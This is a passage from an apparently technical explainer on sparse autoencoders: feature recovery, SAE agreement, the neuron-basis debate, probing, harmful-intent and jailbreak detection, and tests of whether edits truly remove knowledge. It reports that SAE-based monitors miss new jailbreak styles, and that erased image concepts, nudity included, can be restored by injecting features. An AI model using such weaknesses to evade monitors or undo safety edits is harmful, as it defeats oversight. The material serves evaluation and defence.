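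An autoencoder can find the right directions and still activate the wrong features. Suppose the encoder takes a reading along each of the 3,200 true directions, and every active feature has strength 1. An active feature then gets a reading of about 1. But random directions here typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with each other, positive or negative, so 20 active features add noise of about √20 × 0.1 = 0.45 to every reading. By chance, about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features will have readings above 1, compared with about 10 of the 20 active ones. With a threshold of 1, this encoder would mostly activate the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues scored only directions, so the 99.9% doesn't show that the features are active at the right times.

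### One SAE feature for two opposite ones

Direction and activity can be completely mismatched. Suppose a model stores praise along a direction v and complaint along −v. This saves a dimension and works as long as reviews seldom contain both, since the two would cancel. Later layers recover praise as ReLU(v·h) and complaint as ReLU(−v·h). Small networks trained on sparse inputs do learn such antipodal pairs.

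Now suppose an SAE feature has decoder direction v and activation ReLU(v·h − 0.1).

| Review | Activation vector | Feature's activation | Cosine with decoder direction | Cosine, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise of strength 2 | 2v | 1.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Complaint of strength 2 | −2v | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Researchers often ignore the sign, because a direction and its opposite lie on the same line. When they do, they count both praise and complaint as perfectly recovered by the SAE. But the feature is never active on a complaint, however strong, so anyone using it to detect complaints would miss them all.

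The same feature can still steer the model towards complaining. Starting from h = 0, adding −2 times the decoder direction gives −2v, which the later layers process as a complaint of strength 2. Steering works because it bypasses the encoder, but ablating the feature on a complaint changes nothing because the feature is inactive there. Even if steering with a feature works well, using it for monitoring therefore requires testing whether it activates.

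Bal tested for this in the small network. For each of the 22 represented features, he found the SAE feature with the closest direction, ignoring sign. He ran 500 inputs containing only that underlying feature and recorded how often the matched SAE feature was active. He tested a good SAE (k = 4) and a deliberately weak one (k = 13), and later retrained both and repeated the test.

| | Weak SAE | Good SAE |
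|---|---|---|
| First run: matches that were never active | 17 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| First run: how many of those had a cosine of at least 0.90 | 1 | 2 |
| Second run: matches with a cosine of at least 0.90 | 18 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Second run: how many of those were never active | 3 | 2 |

Bal writes in the abstract that up to 77% of features "passing a standard recovery bar" were inactive in the weak SAE. That is 17 of 22 features, but only one of the 17 passed the bar. The second run gives the figure that matches the description, 3 of 18, or 17%. The weak SAE also changed a great deal between runs. SAEs of this kind had recovered about 11% of the features in the earlier comparison, but the retrained one recovered 82%. Bal attributes the differences to numerical settings that led training to different weights, and regards the second run as a check that his finding passed. But such a large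 change suggests that a single weak SAE can't give a meaningful rate.

An SAE feature can still have a nearly perfect cosine with an underlying feature and never be active when that feature is present. In the second run, the good SAE's two silent matches had cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, and both came from antipodal pairs. For example, underlying features 1 and 8 have a cosine similarity of −0.9998, and the same SAE feature was the closest match for both. It was active on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8. Steering it in the negative direction nevertheless raised the network's output for feature 8 by 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average.

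The SAE may have learned a separate feature for each direction, although Bal concludes that it learned one for each shared line and that better training can't remove the problem. SAE activations can't be negative, so a feature pointing along v can't help to rebuild an activation along −v. Another SAE feature probably rebuilds it, with a cosine that, ignoring sign, is just below that of the chosen match. The reconstruction error also suggests this. If it is summed over the eight dimensions, as in the training loss, failing to rebuild feature 8 at all would add roughly 0.017, more than the average total of 0.011 for SAEs with k = 4. Bal kept only the closest match for each feature and does not report whether another SAE feature was active. The matching rule may have picked the wrong feature, in which case keeping the sign of the cosine would correct the match.

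Most of the silent matches in the weak SAE's first run, by contrast, had roughly the right directions but seem to have stayed silent because other features kept filling the top k places.

Bal also audited a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. He used a difference-in-means direction for each concept instead of a known one, computing it from eight prompts with the concept and eight without it. He also lowered the threshold for a match to a cosine of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match that met this threshold, and one of the seven matches was never active on its concept's prompts. This shows that such cases occur, but the rate of 14% has a 95% interval of about 3% to 51%, so we learn almost nothing about how often. Eight prompts are also too few to show that a feature never activates. A feature that is active on a fifth of a concept's occurrences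 would be inactive on all eight prompts about 17% of the time.

One SAE feature was the closest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with positive cosines for some and negative cosines for others. Bal sees this as a sign that the SAE has too few separate directions. But directions estimated from so few prompts may also share a component unrelated to the concepts, and he accepts that cosines alone aren't enough to determine the cause.

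### Agreement between SAEs trained on the same model

When a model's underlying features are unknown, researchers can still check whether different SAEs find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from different random starts and found that only about 30% of the features were shared. Later work by Gerasimov and colleagues makes this disagreement look less serious. The features that change between runs contribute little to reconstruction and fall within the same small subspaces each time, according to the summary of that work in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026). For example, two runs might cover the same plane with different pairs of directions.

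The features also depend on the size of the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE had been missing information. But a larger SAE doesn't give a final list of basic features, because many of its features can be broken down into simpler ones. An "Einstein" feature, for example, can be broken down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The claim that a model has "a feature for Einstein" may therefore be true of one SAE and false of another trained on the same model.

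Ghosh and colleagues tested how much the amount of training data matters. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired the features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature has a consistent partner if both pairings pick the same reference feature, and it is shared if both cosine similarities are also at least 0.7. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

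| Training tokens | ReLU, consistent partner | ReLU, shared | BatchTopK, consistent partner | BatchTopK, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, and often fairly close at 5 million, so it is again weak evidence of which features the SAE has learned. A consistent partner is also weak evidence that two features respond to the same thing. In one such pair, with similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the small-data feature responded to medical words and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with similarity above 0.8, both features responded to comparatives like "more than".

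There are three reasons to be careful with these percentages:

- The study's main comparison has no second SAE trained on 500 million tokens from a different random start. If two such SAEs shared only about 30% of their features, 28.9% would be close to the ceiling.
- The SAEs may have started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely by chance among thousands of features. A shared start would make agreement look higher than it would be between independent runs.
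- It isn't clear how long the smaller runs trained. The paper says that all runs had the same number of optimisation steps, but also that training used each activation only once. At a fixed batch size, the 5-million-token run would then have had a hundredth as many updates, and its features might be unfinished rather than short of data.

### Why agreement would not prove correctness

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when SAEs should agree. As the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed random fraction of it will end up with the same features as one trained on all of it, if four conditions hold:

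1. Both SAEs have the same design and training objective.
2. The average loss on each sample approaches the average over all possible activations.
3. Training gets close to the best possible solution.
4. All the best solutions contain the same features, apart from their order.

The theorem assumes identifiability (condition 4). Even when that condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that the SAEs will agree with each other, and they could agree on features that the model doesn't have.

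In the restaurant example, the model stored complaints about food and service separately, but the merged "complaint" feature had a lower loss on the sour review than separate features did. If most reviews are like that one, every well-trained SAE will learn the merged feature from any random start, and more data will make this more certain. Feature absorption also lowers the training loss, so it could recur across runs too.

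Differences between two SAEs' features don't prove that the features are wrong. Suppose a model has 16,384 underlying features and two SAEs have room for 4,096 each. If each SAE perfectly recovers a random quarter of the underlying features, only about 25% of each SAE's features will also appear in the other.

Agreement between runs is still worth checking, because a feature that appears in only one of ten runs is a poor basis for a claim about the model. If a feature appears in nine, a researcher can write "SAEs of this design reliably learn this feature from this model's activations." The researcher needs other evidence, such as the pathway tests described earlier, to say that the model itself represents the feature.

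### Whether the neurons need untangling at all

Most work on SAEs is based on the view that a model's neurons mix unrelated concepts, which then have to be separated. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the AI company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that this view was largely a misreading, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers could study the neurons directly, with the advantage that neurons are part of the model.

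Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It long served as evidence that networks pack unrelated things together, but he now thinks it detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases are useful because a V-shape detector and a mixed "cat and car" neuron should respond to them differently.

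He explains most of the remaining mixtures as a neuron growing related offshoots during training. One neuron responded to "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. These are his estimates:

| Model | Earlier result | Cammarata's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1, last layer | Almost no neurons easily interpretable | 99–100%, after improvements to the architecture |
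| GPT-2 XL | 1.7% of neurons interpreted in 2023 | About 70% of a random 500 have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | None given | About 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Counting poles separately makes sense for the same reason that the sign matters in an antipodal pair. But a neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative then counts as two clean poles, so the 90% is not a share of neurons.

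The blog thezvi objects to presenting the progress as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because the two figures come from different models and methods. Even the 70% for GPT-2 XL, which is at least the same model, relied on newer AI tools and may have used a looser standard.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, mainly disputes the essay's standard for calling a neuron single-meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports his view that the standard is too loose and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. This matters because a broad enough description will cover almost any mixture. "V shapes" makes predictions that could fail, but it is harder to say what would count against a description that stretches from "iy" to "do it yourself". Nanda also worries about completeness, since knowing part of what each neuron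 does wouldn't guarantee that researchers understand what several of them do in combination.

Other work gives some support for using neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, which removes one reason for preferring SAEs when tracing circuits. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the model's output rather than what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still add one concept on one input and an unrelated one on another. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model state a fact wrongly usually requires changing many neurons, so a neuron that is easy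 to interpret may still be only a small part of an explanation.

Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. The paper includes random directions as a baseline, but Cammarata co-wrote it, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The blinded ratings in the 2023 Anthropic study clearly favoured SAE features over neurons, but that study used a tiny model. Cammarata argues that neurons become narrower as models grow, so both results could be right. A fair comparison would put neurons and SAE features from the same large model through the same tests, with the same hard negatives and raters who don't know which is which. Researchers could also use the neurons to check the SAEs. Each neuron adds to the residual stream along a direction that the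 model's weights specify exactly, so if single neurons are the model's units, a good SAE should recover many of those directions.

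## Testing whether information can be read out or has been removed

Researchers can use texts labelled for a concept to test whether a language model's activations reveal it, even though nobody knows the model's underlying features. A company might want a detector for harmful requests, or might want to show that an edit has removed a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. Both goals involve claims about what information the activations contain, and people often draw stronger conclusions from probes than the results support.

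### Four statements about information

Suppose we have labelled each review by whether it contains a complaint. We could then say any of these:

1. The information is present: some function of the activation predicts the label better than guessing does.
2. A linear probe can read it: a weighted sum of the activation's numbers is enough.
3. A few features carry it: a probe limited to, say, five SAE features predicts the label.
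4. The model uses it: the later layers' output depends on it.

The second and third statements each imply the first, but none of the three implies the fourth. Supporting the fourth requires the editing and pathway tests described earlier. A model can also use information that no linear probe can read and that no small set of features carries.

The first statement is weaker than it sounds, because an early layer's activation identifies the current word and so contains any information that can be worked out from the word, including whether its number of letters is even. To be useful, a claim therefore has to include the kind of probe used.

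### What the features can add

The encoder computes the feature activations from h alone, as z = f(h), so any prediction based on z can also be made from h by running the encoder first. The features and the reconstruction b + Dz therefore can't hold more information about a concept than h does, but they can hold less. Since h = b + Dz + e, any information they lack has to involve the reconstruction error e.

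For a linear probe with weights w, we can calculate how much each part contributes to the reading:

w·h = w·b + z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + w·e

Suppose b is zero and the probe's reading on a review is 3.0. A feature labelled "complaint" contributes 1.2, many other features together contribute 1.0, and e contributes 0.8. Ablating the labelled feature lowers the reading to 1.8. If the probe classifies any review with a reading above 1 as a complaint, its classification doesn't change. The probe can also classify a review as a complaint when the labelled feature was inactive from the start, because a more specific feature may have absorbed the case or e may carry the information.

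Although features can't add information, they can make it easier to read. In the antipodal pair from the previous section, praise lies along v and complaint along −v. No linear probe can separate opinionated reviews from neutral ones here, because a neutral review (0) lies between strong praise (2 along v) and a strong complaint (−2). An SAE with one feature for each direction solves this, since the two activations add up to 2 for either strong review and 0 for the neutral one. A small neural network trained on h could do the same, so a fair test of SAE probes should compare them with nonlinear probes on h as well as linear ones.

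### SAE probes against probes on raw activations

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They expected SAE features to help most when the training data were poor, because a probe that chooses among a few meaningful features has fewer ways to fit noise.

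The researchers used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each SAE probe, they kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

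The researchers used validation data to choose one method for each dataset, so that methods would not get credit for scoring well on the test set by chance. They then compared the test scores with and without SAE probes among the methods to choose from.

| Condition | What varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets; average score fell slightly |
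| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted test data | Eight datasets with, for example, a new language | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation data don't resemble the test data.

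One dataset is for detecting whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A feature described as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on the English test sentences, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. The feature was not active on the French phrase at all. A monitor built on it would have missed living rooms in French, and the feature's description did not mention this limitation.

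SAE probes won on fewer datasets when they were compared with stronger baselines. An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each feature's highest activation over all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added probes on the raw activations that learn how much weight to give each token, the SAE share fell to 8.7%. These percentages are based on few datasets. The paper describes a random sample of 60, but the three figures match 1, 9 and 4 out of 46.

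*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers' summary of their project, reports that promising results disappeared throughout the project once they found a strong baseline. This is good evidence that SAE probes add little for tasks of this kind, but it doesn't show that the features lack the information, because a probe can score slightly below the baseline and still be accurate.

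### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar negative result in 2025. They tried to detect harmful user requests, including ones disguised by a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past a model's safeguards. Two of them, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also worked on the previous study, so the two results aren't fully independent.

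The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and tested on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with other jailbreaks. Some harmless test prompts were made to look harmful, for example by asking the model to repeat a harmful request in capital letters.

- A linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompts.
- No single SAE feature could fit even the training data.
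- Probes with about 20 features worked on prompts like those in training, but did distinctly worse on the new kinds.
- Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.
- A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did significantly worse on the new kinds than one on the original activations.

The last result matters most for locating the information because this probe could use every feature at once, so a limit on the number of features can't explain its lower score. Smith and colleagues take the lower score as a sign that the SAE discards relevant information, which would then be in e. The information may instead survive in the reconstruction, but the probe learned a direction that doesn't carry over to new prompts. Training a probe on reconstructions of some of the new prompts, and testing it on reconstructions of others of the same kind, would distinguish these explanations.

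The team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority but keep SAEs as one tool among others. In the comments on their post, Sam Marks, who worked on sparse feature circuits, objected that sparse probing doesn't test how well an SAE decomposes activations, because even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, a question that isn't specific to SAEs. The team replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that a large gap between the two kinds of probe suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts.

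Another commenter explained how an accurate SAE could do worse than a probe. The model might represent a concept that correlates at 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmarks define it, but isn't quite the same. A feature that matched the model's concept exactly would then score lower on the benchmark than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. The gap is therefore strong evidence against using these features to detect harmful intent, but weaker evidence that they don't match the model's concepts.

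### Looking for concepts nobody has labelled

Researchers can't train a supervised probe for a concept that nobody has thought to label. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues (2025) to support using SAEs for exploration, in which researchers look through a reusable set of features without first choosing a prediction task. In its replies, the DeepMind team also names discovery and hypothesis generation as the best current uses of SAEs.

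In both probing studies, SAE features helped researchers find superficial differences between the classes in a dataset. The DeepMind team used SAE features to find that harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and corrected this before comparing the probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82. The feature responds mainly to full stops and other punctuation, and the AI texts in that dataset were more likely to end in a full stop.

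Another feature, which responds to ungrammatical text, disagreed with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Three language models judged 1,000 sentences from the dataset, and their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single feature agreed with the vote more often than a probe with 128 features did, and the probe did much better than logistic regression. Over the whole test set, all three classifiers were about equally accurate, so the feature must have done worse on the other sentences.

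Logistic regression on the raw activations could have led to both discoveries. When the researchers ran the human-or-AI classifier on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most to punctuation. The grammar classifier also flagged sentences that were wrongly labelled as correct. The discoveries are real, but they don't show that researchers needed an SAE to make them. To test that claim, one could give two groups the same data and time, provide one with SAE features and the other with probes and text search, and count each group's confirmed findings.

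Marks sees more promise in a different use, where researchers know which cue a classifier should ignore but have no labelled data that isolates it. In their work on sparse feature circuits, he and his colleagues removed gender features from a profession classifier without using such data. He acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text also works well for that task.

### Testing whether an edit removed the information

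An edit that stops a model from mentioning a subject may leave the information about it in place. A removal test looks for what is left, in roughly this order:

1. Apply the edit, keeping e, and confirm that the behaviour stops.
2. Train new probes on the edited activations, starting with a linear one and moving on to more flexible ones. Test them on texts that played no part in training the probes or choosing the edit.
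3. Do the same at later layers and on other tokens.
4. Try to restore the behaviour by editing activations or parameters.
5. Fine-tune the edited model on a few examples and measure how quickly the behaviour returns.

The probes must be trained after the edit because an old probe relies on the directions that the edit changed. After the ablation in the restaurant example, the sour review was at (0.1, 0) and the glowing one at (0, 0). A probe trained before the ablation might classify a review as a complaint when the two numbers add up to more than 1. It would put both reviews in the same class, although a new probe could still separate them.

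A signal of 0.1 may be too faint to matter, though. Adding noise before training the probe gives some idea of how fragile the signal is. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on the first number, the AUROC for telling these two reviews apart falls from 1 to 0.76, and with a standard deviation of 0.5 it falls to 0.56.

Later layers matter because attention can bring the information back from other tokens. If a researcher edits only the last token at layer 12, probes there may drop to chance while probes at layer 20 still score 0.90. The edit would then have removed the information from that token at layer 12 but not from the rest of the model's computation.

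### When a flexible probe learns the task itself

A flexible probe can learn to predict a concept that the activation doesn't itself represent. Suppose an activation identifies only the current word. A large enough probe can learn from labelled examples that "table" is usually a noun and "eat" a verb, then label those words when they appear again. Its high score would show that the activation identifies words, but not that the model represents parts of speech.

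The control is to give every word a random label, keep that label the same wherever the word occurs, and train the same probe to predict it. If the probe reaches 95% accuracy on the real labels and 93% on the random ones, nearly all of its success could come from memorising words. If it reaches only 55% on the random labels, the activation makes the real ones much easier to learn. If a word's label varied at random between occurrences, no probe could predict it on new text, so the control could not show how much the probe can memorise. Another useful check is to test the probe on words missing from its training data.

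After an edit meant to remove a concept, a probe may still reconstruct it from information about the words that remains in the activations. This matters because later layers might be able to do the same, but it doesn't show that the edit left the model's own representation of the concept intact. To check what the probe relies on, researchers can train the same kind of probe on the text alone. If that probe does just as well, the one trained on the edited activations may be using only the remaining information about the words.

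### A hidden signal in a small network

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, tested removal in a network small enough to trace completely. The network was an ordinary autoencoder, not an SAE trained on a language model, and it compressed 16 inputs, each present 10% of the time, into four numbers and rebuilt them. The researchers trained it to stop rebuilding one input, B. In the main experiments, B pointed in the opposite direction to another input, A.

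They first trained only the output side, so the four compressed numbers couldn't change. B's output became nearly silent, with an AUROC of 0.505 for detecting B. Resetting only that output's offset to its earlier value raised the AUROC to 0.815. Another repair, which took the absolute value of the signal before the output, also increased the output, but its AUROC was 0.159 because it responded more strongly when B was absent. Tests of whether a behaviour has been restored therefore need to include inputs without the target, or any increase in output will look like a recovery.

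The researchers then let the compression change as well. The length of B's contribution to the four numbers fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, about 1% of its original size. These are the AUROCs of new probes, with and without noise equal to 10% of the typical size of the original signal:

| Probe | Before | Before, with noise | After | After, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.867 | 0.866 | 0.511 | 0.502 |
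| Boosted decision trees | 0.931 | 0.915 | 0.722 | 0.502 |

A researcher who tried only the linear probe would have concluded that the information was gone. Samanta and colleagues conclude that training weakened B but did not completely delete it, and they describe the tree probe as exploratory.

Much of the 0.722 may come from a peculiarity of the network. The other 15 inputs are all absent 0.9¹⁵ = 20.6% of the time. In those cases, the four numbers are exactly zero if B is absent and very slightly different from zero if it is present. Decision trees can pick out such tiny differences, but a linear probe mostly can't. A probe that succeeded only in these cases and guessed in all others would have an AUROC of

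1 − ½ × (1 − 0.206)² = 0.68.

Noise would hide the difference, as it did here. A language model's activation is almost never exactly zero, so we can infer little from the 0.722 about how much a tree probe would recover after an edit to a real model. The result does show that a linear probe at chance isn't enough to establish removal.

Removing one piece of information can also damage another. In this network, A and B share an axis, so deleting B's direction from the compressed numbers also deleted A's and raised the error in rebuilding A from 0.020 to 0.046. A removal test should therefore measure what else the edit damaged.

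### Bringing erased concepts back in an image model

Concept erasure changes an image generator so that it no longer draws a chosen subject. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to test whether the generator can draw an erased subject again without any change to the weights or the prompt. They applied six erasure methods to 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 67 of the 78 combinations gave enough suitable images to test.

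For each combination, they trained SAEs on the original model and chose 30 features whose response to the concept had weakened after erasure. They added these features' directions to the erased model's activations, in the proportions found in the original model. As a control, they assigned the same values to randomly chosen features. A concept counted as recovered if an automatic detector scored the resulting images significantly higher than the control images and the share in which it found the concept was at least 20 percentage points higher.

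| Type of concept | Combinations recovered |
|---|---|
| Nudity | 5 of 5 |
| Objects | 21 of 23 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 9 of 20 |
| Artistic styles | 5 of 19 |

All five recovered styles are versions of Seurat, whose paintings consist of small dots.

These counts use a lenient standard, because the researchers tried two rules for choosing layers and counted a success under either. Separately, the rules recovered 22 and 37 of the 67 combinations. The researchers also made some design choices after seeing test results, and they call the whole comparison exploratory. When they fixed the method in advance and generated new images for one combination, an erased cat, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 images, compared with none of 48 for the control. That difference is below their 20-point margin, and the same combination had scored 76% in the exploratory test. In a pilot with a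 newer image model, the result was 11 of 48, compared with 8 of 48 for the control, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Further controls, all of the same size, help to explain what the edit does. Under the more successful layer rule, these are the average shares of images in which the detector found the concept:

| Edit to the erased model | Concept detected |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
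| Random features | 2% |
| Features chosen for a different concept | 4% |
| Difference in means, without an SAE | 20% |
| Features chosen for the erased concept | 40% |

The effect is therefore specific to the concept. The SAE features did better than a plain direction on average, but for styles the plain direction did better, with 37% compared with 24% for the features.

But the injected direction comes from the original model, so the test gives the erased model some of the information it is supposed to have lost. The direction can make the subject appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Shi and colleagues leave open whether the erased model kept the concept or only the ability to draw whatever the direction describes. Injecting the same direction into a model trained without the concept would help settle this, if the two models represent images similarly enough.

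The detector can also register an object when an image shows only a fragment of it, such as cat fur without a cat. In a sample of images from the erased-cat experiment, three human raters judged that 10 of 20 edited images and 1 of 20 random-control images showed a recognisable cat in the scene the prompt asked for.

### Relearning after unlearning

Relearning tests measure how easily training brings a lost ability back. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which light fine-tuning restored erased behaviour in image models. For a language model, researchers could fine-tune the edited model on a few questions about the removed subject, then test it on other questions whose answers the first set doesn't reveal.

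Researchers also need to fine-tune a comparable model that never learned the subject. Suppose fine-tuning on 50 questions raises the edited model's accuracy on the other questions from 30% to 70%. If the comparison model goes from 30% to 35%, the edited model probably kept much of the knowledge. If the comparison model also reaches 70%, the training questions taught the subject or the test format, and the result doesn't show how much knowledge the edited model had kept.

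Some SAE-based unlearning methods, such as SAeUron for image models, suppress features only while the model runs and leave its weights unchanged. Anyone who has the weights can switch off such an edit, so no test could show that the model itself has lost the knowledge. A relearning test with the edit left on can still show whether the model learns to work around it. There are also doubts about how well this kind of suppression works. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Farrell and colleagues in which holding features at fixed values was less effective than simpler methods at removing knowledge about bioweapons.

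### Wording for "readable", "not detected" and "removed"

The numbers in these examples are invented.

| Term | What the researcher found | Wording the result allows |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A linear probe works on new texts | "A linear probe on layer 12 detects X with an AUROC of 0.93 on held-out texts." |
| Readable from a few features | A restricted probe works, but less well | "Five features give an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.93 for the full activation." |
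| Not detected by this probe | A new probe is near chance after the edit | "After the edit, a linear probe trained on 1,000 texts had an AUROC of 0.51 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.57). We did not test other probes." |
| Suppressed | The behaviour stopped, but a probe or a restoration test succeeded | "The model no longer mentions X on these prompts, but a tree-based probe still detects it at layer 12." |
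| Removed, within stated limits | Linear and flexible probes failed at this layer and later ones, restoration failed, and relearning was as slow as in a model that never learned X | "We found no remaining information about X with these probes, at these layers, or in these restoration and relearning tests." |

The interval in the third row is roughly what 200 test texts with the concept and 200 without it would give. A near-chance result is also more convincing if the researcher has shown that the probe can detect a weak signal added on purpose. "Removed" without qualification would mean that no probe could ever succeed, which experiments cannot establish.

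## Turning the evidence into a claim, with one audit worked through

A study of an SAE feature usually reports several tests, and their results often support different conclusions. The author then has to decide what claim the results justify when taken together. Two recent proposals give rules for deciding this.

### Two ways to grade the evidence

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence separately for four kinds of claim. In plainer words, their grades are:

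| Claim | Weak | Moderate | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description: "It responds to X" | The label fits examples picked because they activate the feature | The label predicts activation on new texts with and without X | The label also survives hard negatives and counterexamples, and fits this feature better than similar ones |
| Prediction: "It tells us when Y will happen" | A correlation in the data used to find it | It predicts new cases, and the study compares it with a sensible baseline | It works on new kinds of data with accurate probabilities, the baseline had the same labels, and the study checked for confounds and leaks |
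| Mechanism: "The model uses it to compute Y" | Features are active together, or an edit without proper controls changes Y | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | The study also varies the relevant meaning in the input, rules out reconstruction error, and tests other routes |
| Control: "We can use it to change Y" | A few successful examples | It beats a baseline, and the study checks side effects | The baseline had equal tuning, and the study tests whether the effect holds across settings and lasts |

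Each grade applies to one claim in one setting, not to a whole paper, so the same feature can have stronger evidence for control and weak evidence for mechanism. The table has no row for feature recovery or for removing information, although the survey discusses both.

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims that a component carries out some computation in a model, covers five kinds of validity:

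- **Construct:** whether the claim is definite enough for evidence to count against it.
- **Internal:** whether edits to the component change the behaviour as claimed.
- **External:** whether the effect holds at other strengths, on other prompts and in other models.
- **Measurement:** whether a repeat, such as a second SAE, gives the same result.
- **Interpretive:** whether the wording goes further than the evidence.

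The framework judges a claim by its weakest dimension instead of giving an overall score. Its verdicts range from "Proposed" through "Causally suggestive", "Mechanistically supported" and "Triangulated" to "Validated". Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* requires a partial verdict to name the kinds of validity that nobody has addressed, so that later papers can't quote it as if it were complete.

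The two schemes can give the same evidence very different grades:

| Evidence | Survey | Mechanistic Validity |
|---|---|---|
| The label passes hard negatives and comparison with similar features; no edits | Stronger, for description | Proposed |
| Ablation weakens the behaviour more than random controls do | Moderate, for mechanism | Causally suggestive |
| Steering beats an equally tuned baseline with few side effects; ablation does nothing | Moderate or stronger, for control | No tier fits |

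Mechanistic Validity has a single ladder because it is about mechanisms, so a good detector or steering tool doesn't clearly fit on it. Its second tier also requires that removing the component changes the behaviour. A feature would therefore fail if a backup compensated for its removal, even if the model uses that feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues don't require this, and want researchers to choose controls that suit the claim instead of working through a fixed list.

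The two also read the existing evidence differently. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* on SAE features rates them as a class between "Proposed" and "Causally suggestive", and finds no evidence about the algorithm that any feature takes part in. Lamsiyah and colleagues count sparse feature circuits as evidence of a mechanistic role in the tasks tested. The case study describes a typical feature without sampling any, so its rating of the whole class is only loosely supported.

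Neither scheme specifies how large an effect has to be or how many controls are enough. Mechanistic Validity does set some thresholds, but they differ between its pages. On one page, "Mechanistically supported" requires only that specificity and consistency be partly addressed. *Verdict Tier 3* requires both to be fully addressed, plus a reliability of 0.7.

Nobody seems to have checked whether claims with higher grades are more often true. Researchers could test this on models with known mechanisms. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), a call for shared guidelines, points to InterpBench, a set of 86 partly synthetic transformers with known circuits. Researchers could grade claims about these models without looking at the known circuits, then count how many claims at each grade were right.

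### A feature that seemed to explain GPT-2's mistakes

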